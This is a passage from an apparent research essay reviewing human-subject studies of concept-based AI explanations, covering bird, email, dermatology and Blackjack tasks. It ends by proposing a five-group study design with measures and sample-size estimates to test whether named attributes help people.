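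A comparison between photographs is more persuasive. People were right about 88 per cent of the birds for which they edited an attribute and 79 per cent of the others. The advantage remained among people who edited at least once, so differences between people are a less likely explanation. But people may have edited mostly when they could see the bird's features clearly, and those birds would have been easier to get right anyway.

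The instructions also differed between groups. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the attribute groups learned which attributes point to which species, with pictures showing where to look. This extra instruction might have produced their higher accuracy even without the model's report on each bird.

The names shown to participants also differed from what the detectors had learned. The attribute called "crested head" was labelled "brown crown" in the CUB data used to train its detector, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" was labelled "buff nape". Participants read definitions of the new names, so they looked for a crest while the detector had been trained to recognise a colour. An explanation can evidently accompany better decisions even when its words describe the classifier wrongly, so higher accuracy is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

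The email experiment used vaguer concepts, such as "operational tone". Two of the researchers labelled the test items independently and agreed on 90 per cent of the bird attributes but only 74 per cent of the email concepts. As with the birds, participants edited email concepts mostly when the model had them wrong, but editing didn't make their answers more accurate. Seeing the concepts did help them resist the model's mistakes. They correctly classified 68 per cent of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. Editing may help only when the attributes are clear, but the two tasks also differed in familiarity, so the comparison can't establish this.

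Other studies suggest that corrections by real people are less effective than simulated ones. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with dermatology expertise to each diagnose ten skin images with the help of a bottleneck model. Only 14 of their 93 edits to the model's attributes changed its diagnosis. The edits often made the attributes more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that people tend to correct attributes the model doesn't rely on.

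They also had 104 people play Blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the named concepts behind the advice significantly improved play. With the more accurate model, for instance, correct moves rose from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent. Being able to edit the concepts did not significantly improve play any further. Both results are tentative because each group had only 13 people.

Editing can also mislead people. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) describes a bird classifier whose users could choose which regions it compares. In one case, a user's choice changed the classifier's answer from Rufous Hummingbird, which was correct, to Anna's Hummingbird, and this made people more likely to reject the correct label. In another case, the change helped people reject a wrong label.

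It is generally easier to show that a prediction helps people than that an explanation adds anything. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared the decisions people made alone, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to improve decisions, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. People could sometimes tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations had no significant effect on this ability.

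In a more encouraging medical study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of support without explanations. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) had reported more trust and confidence, but these are useful only if they rise when the system is right and fall when it is wrong.

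### A study of named attributes

No study described here tests whether the attribute named by the 2022 procedure helps people more than its highlighted regions do. Such a study could assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | What people see with each photograph |
|---|---|
| Alone | nothing else |
| Label | the classifier's label |
| Regions | the label and the two highlighted regions |
| Explanation | the label, the regions and the attribute that the procedure names |
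| Field guide | the label, the regions and another attribute of the same part that separates the two species |

The Field guide group is the most important control. Its attribute comes from checked species descriptions rather than from the classifier. If this group does as well as the Explanation group, people benefit from hearing about a real difference between the birds, not from learning how the classifier decided. All five groups should get the same introduction to the species and their attributes, so that the instructions don't give any group an advantage.

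The photographs should show the relevant parts and include the classifier's real mistakes at about their usual rate. Some correct labels should come with a wrong attribute, to test whether people then reject the label. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes the correctness of an AI's suggestion about a bird from the quality of its explanation.

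Each meaning of "interpretable" needs its own measure:

1. **Understanding:** people mark the named attribute in new photographs, and the researchers check how often they agree.
2. **Prediction:** people see a photograph and two edits, such as a repainted bill and a shortened one, and say which will weaken the classifier's decision more. The researchers have already run the classifier on both.
3. **Decisions:** people identify the bird with their group's support. The results for correct and incorrect labels stay separate, because an average can hide blind trust.
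4. **Learning:** people identify new birds without any support.

The study should count everyone it assigned to a group, including people who ignore the words. Attention checks should be equally easy to notice in every group. In the sparrow experiment, 130 of the 196 people who failed a check were in the group without support, possibly because they weren't used to reading text on the screen. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive.

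The study must also be large enough to detect an improvement. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 79 to 83 per cent, it needs about 1,500 answers per group, even if all the answers are independent. The sparrow experiment had about 850. Detecting a rise from 55 to 65 per cent on photographs the classifier got wrong takes about 370 answers per group, and the sparrow experiment had about 170. If each person saw 40 photographs, eight of them misclassified, 100 people per group would provide 4,000 answers, including 800 on misclassified photographs. That leaves some margin for similarity between answers from the same person.

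The researchers should decide in advance which results would count against the explanation. If the Explanation group identifies birds no better than the Regions group, the words don't help with decisions. If it does better when the label is right but worse by the same amount when the label is wrong, the words only make people trust the label more. If it predicts the effects of the edits no better than the Field guide group, the words haven't helped people understand the classifier, even if they have taught people about birds.
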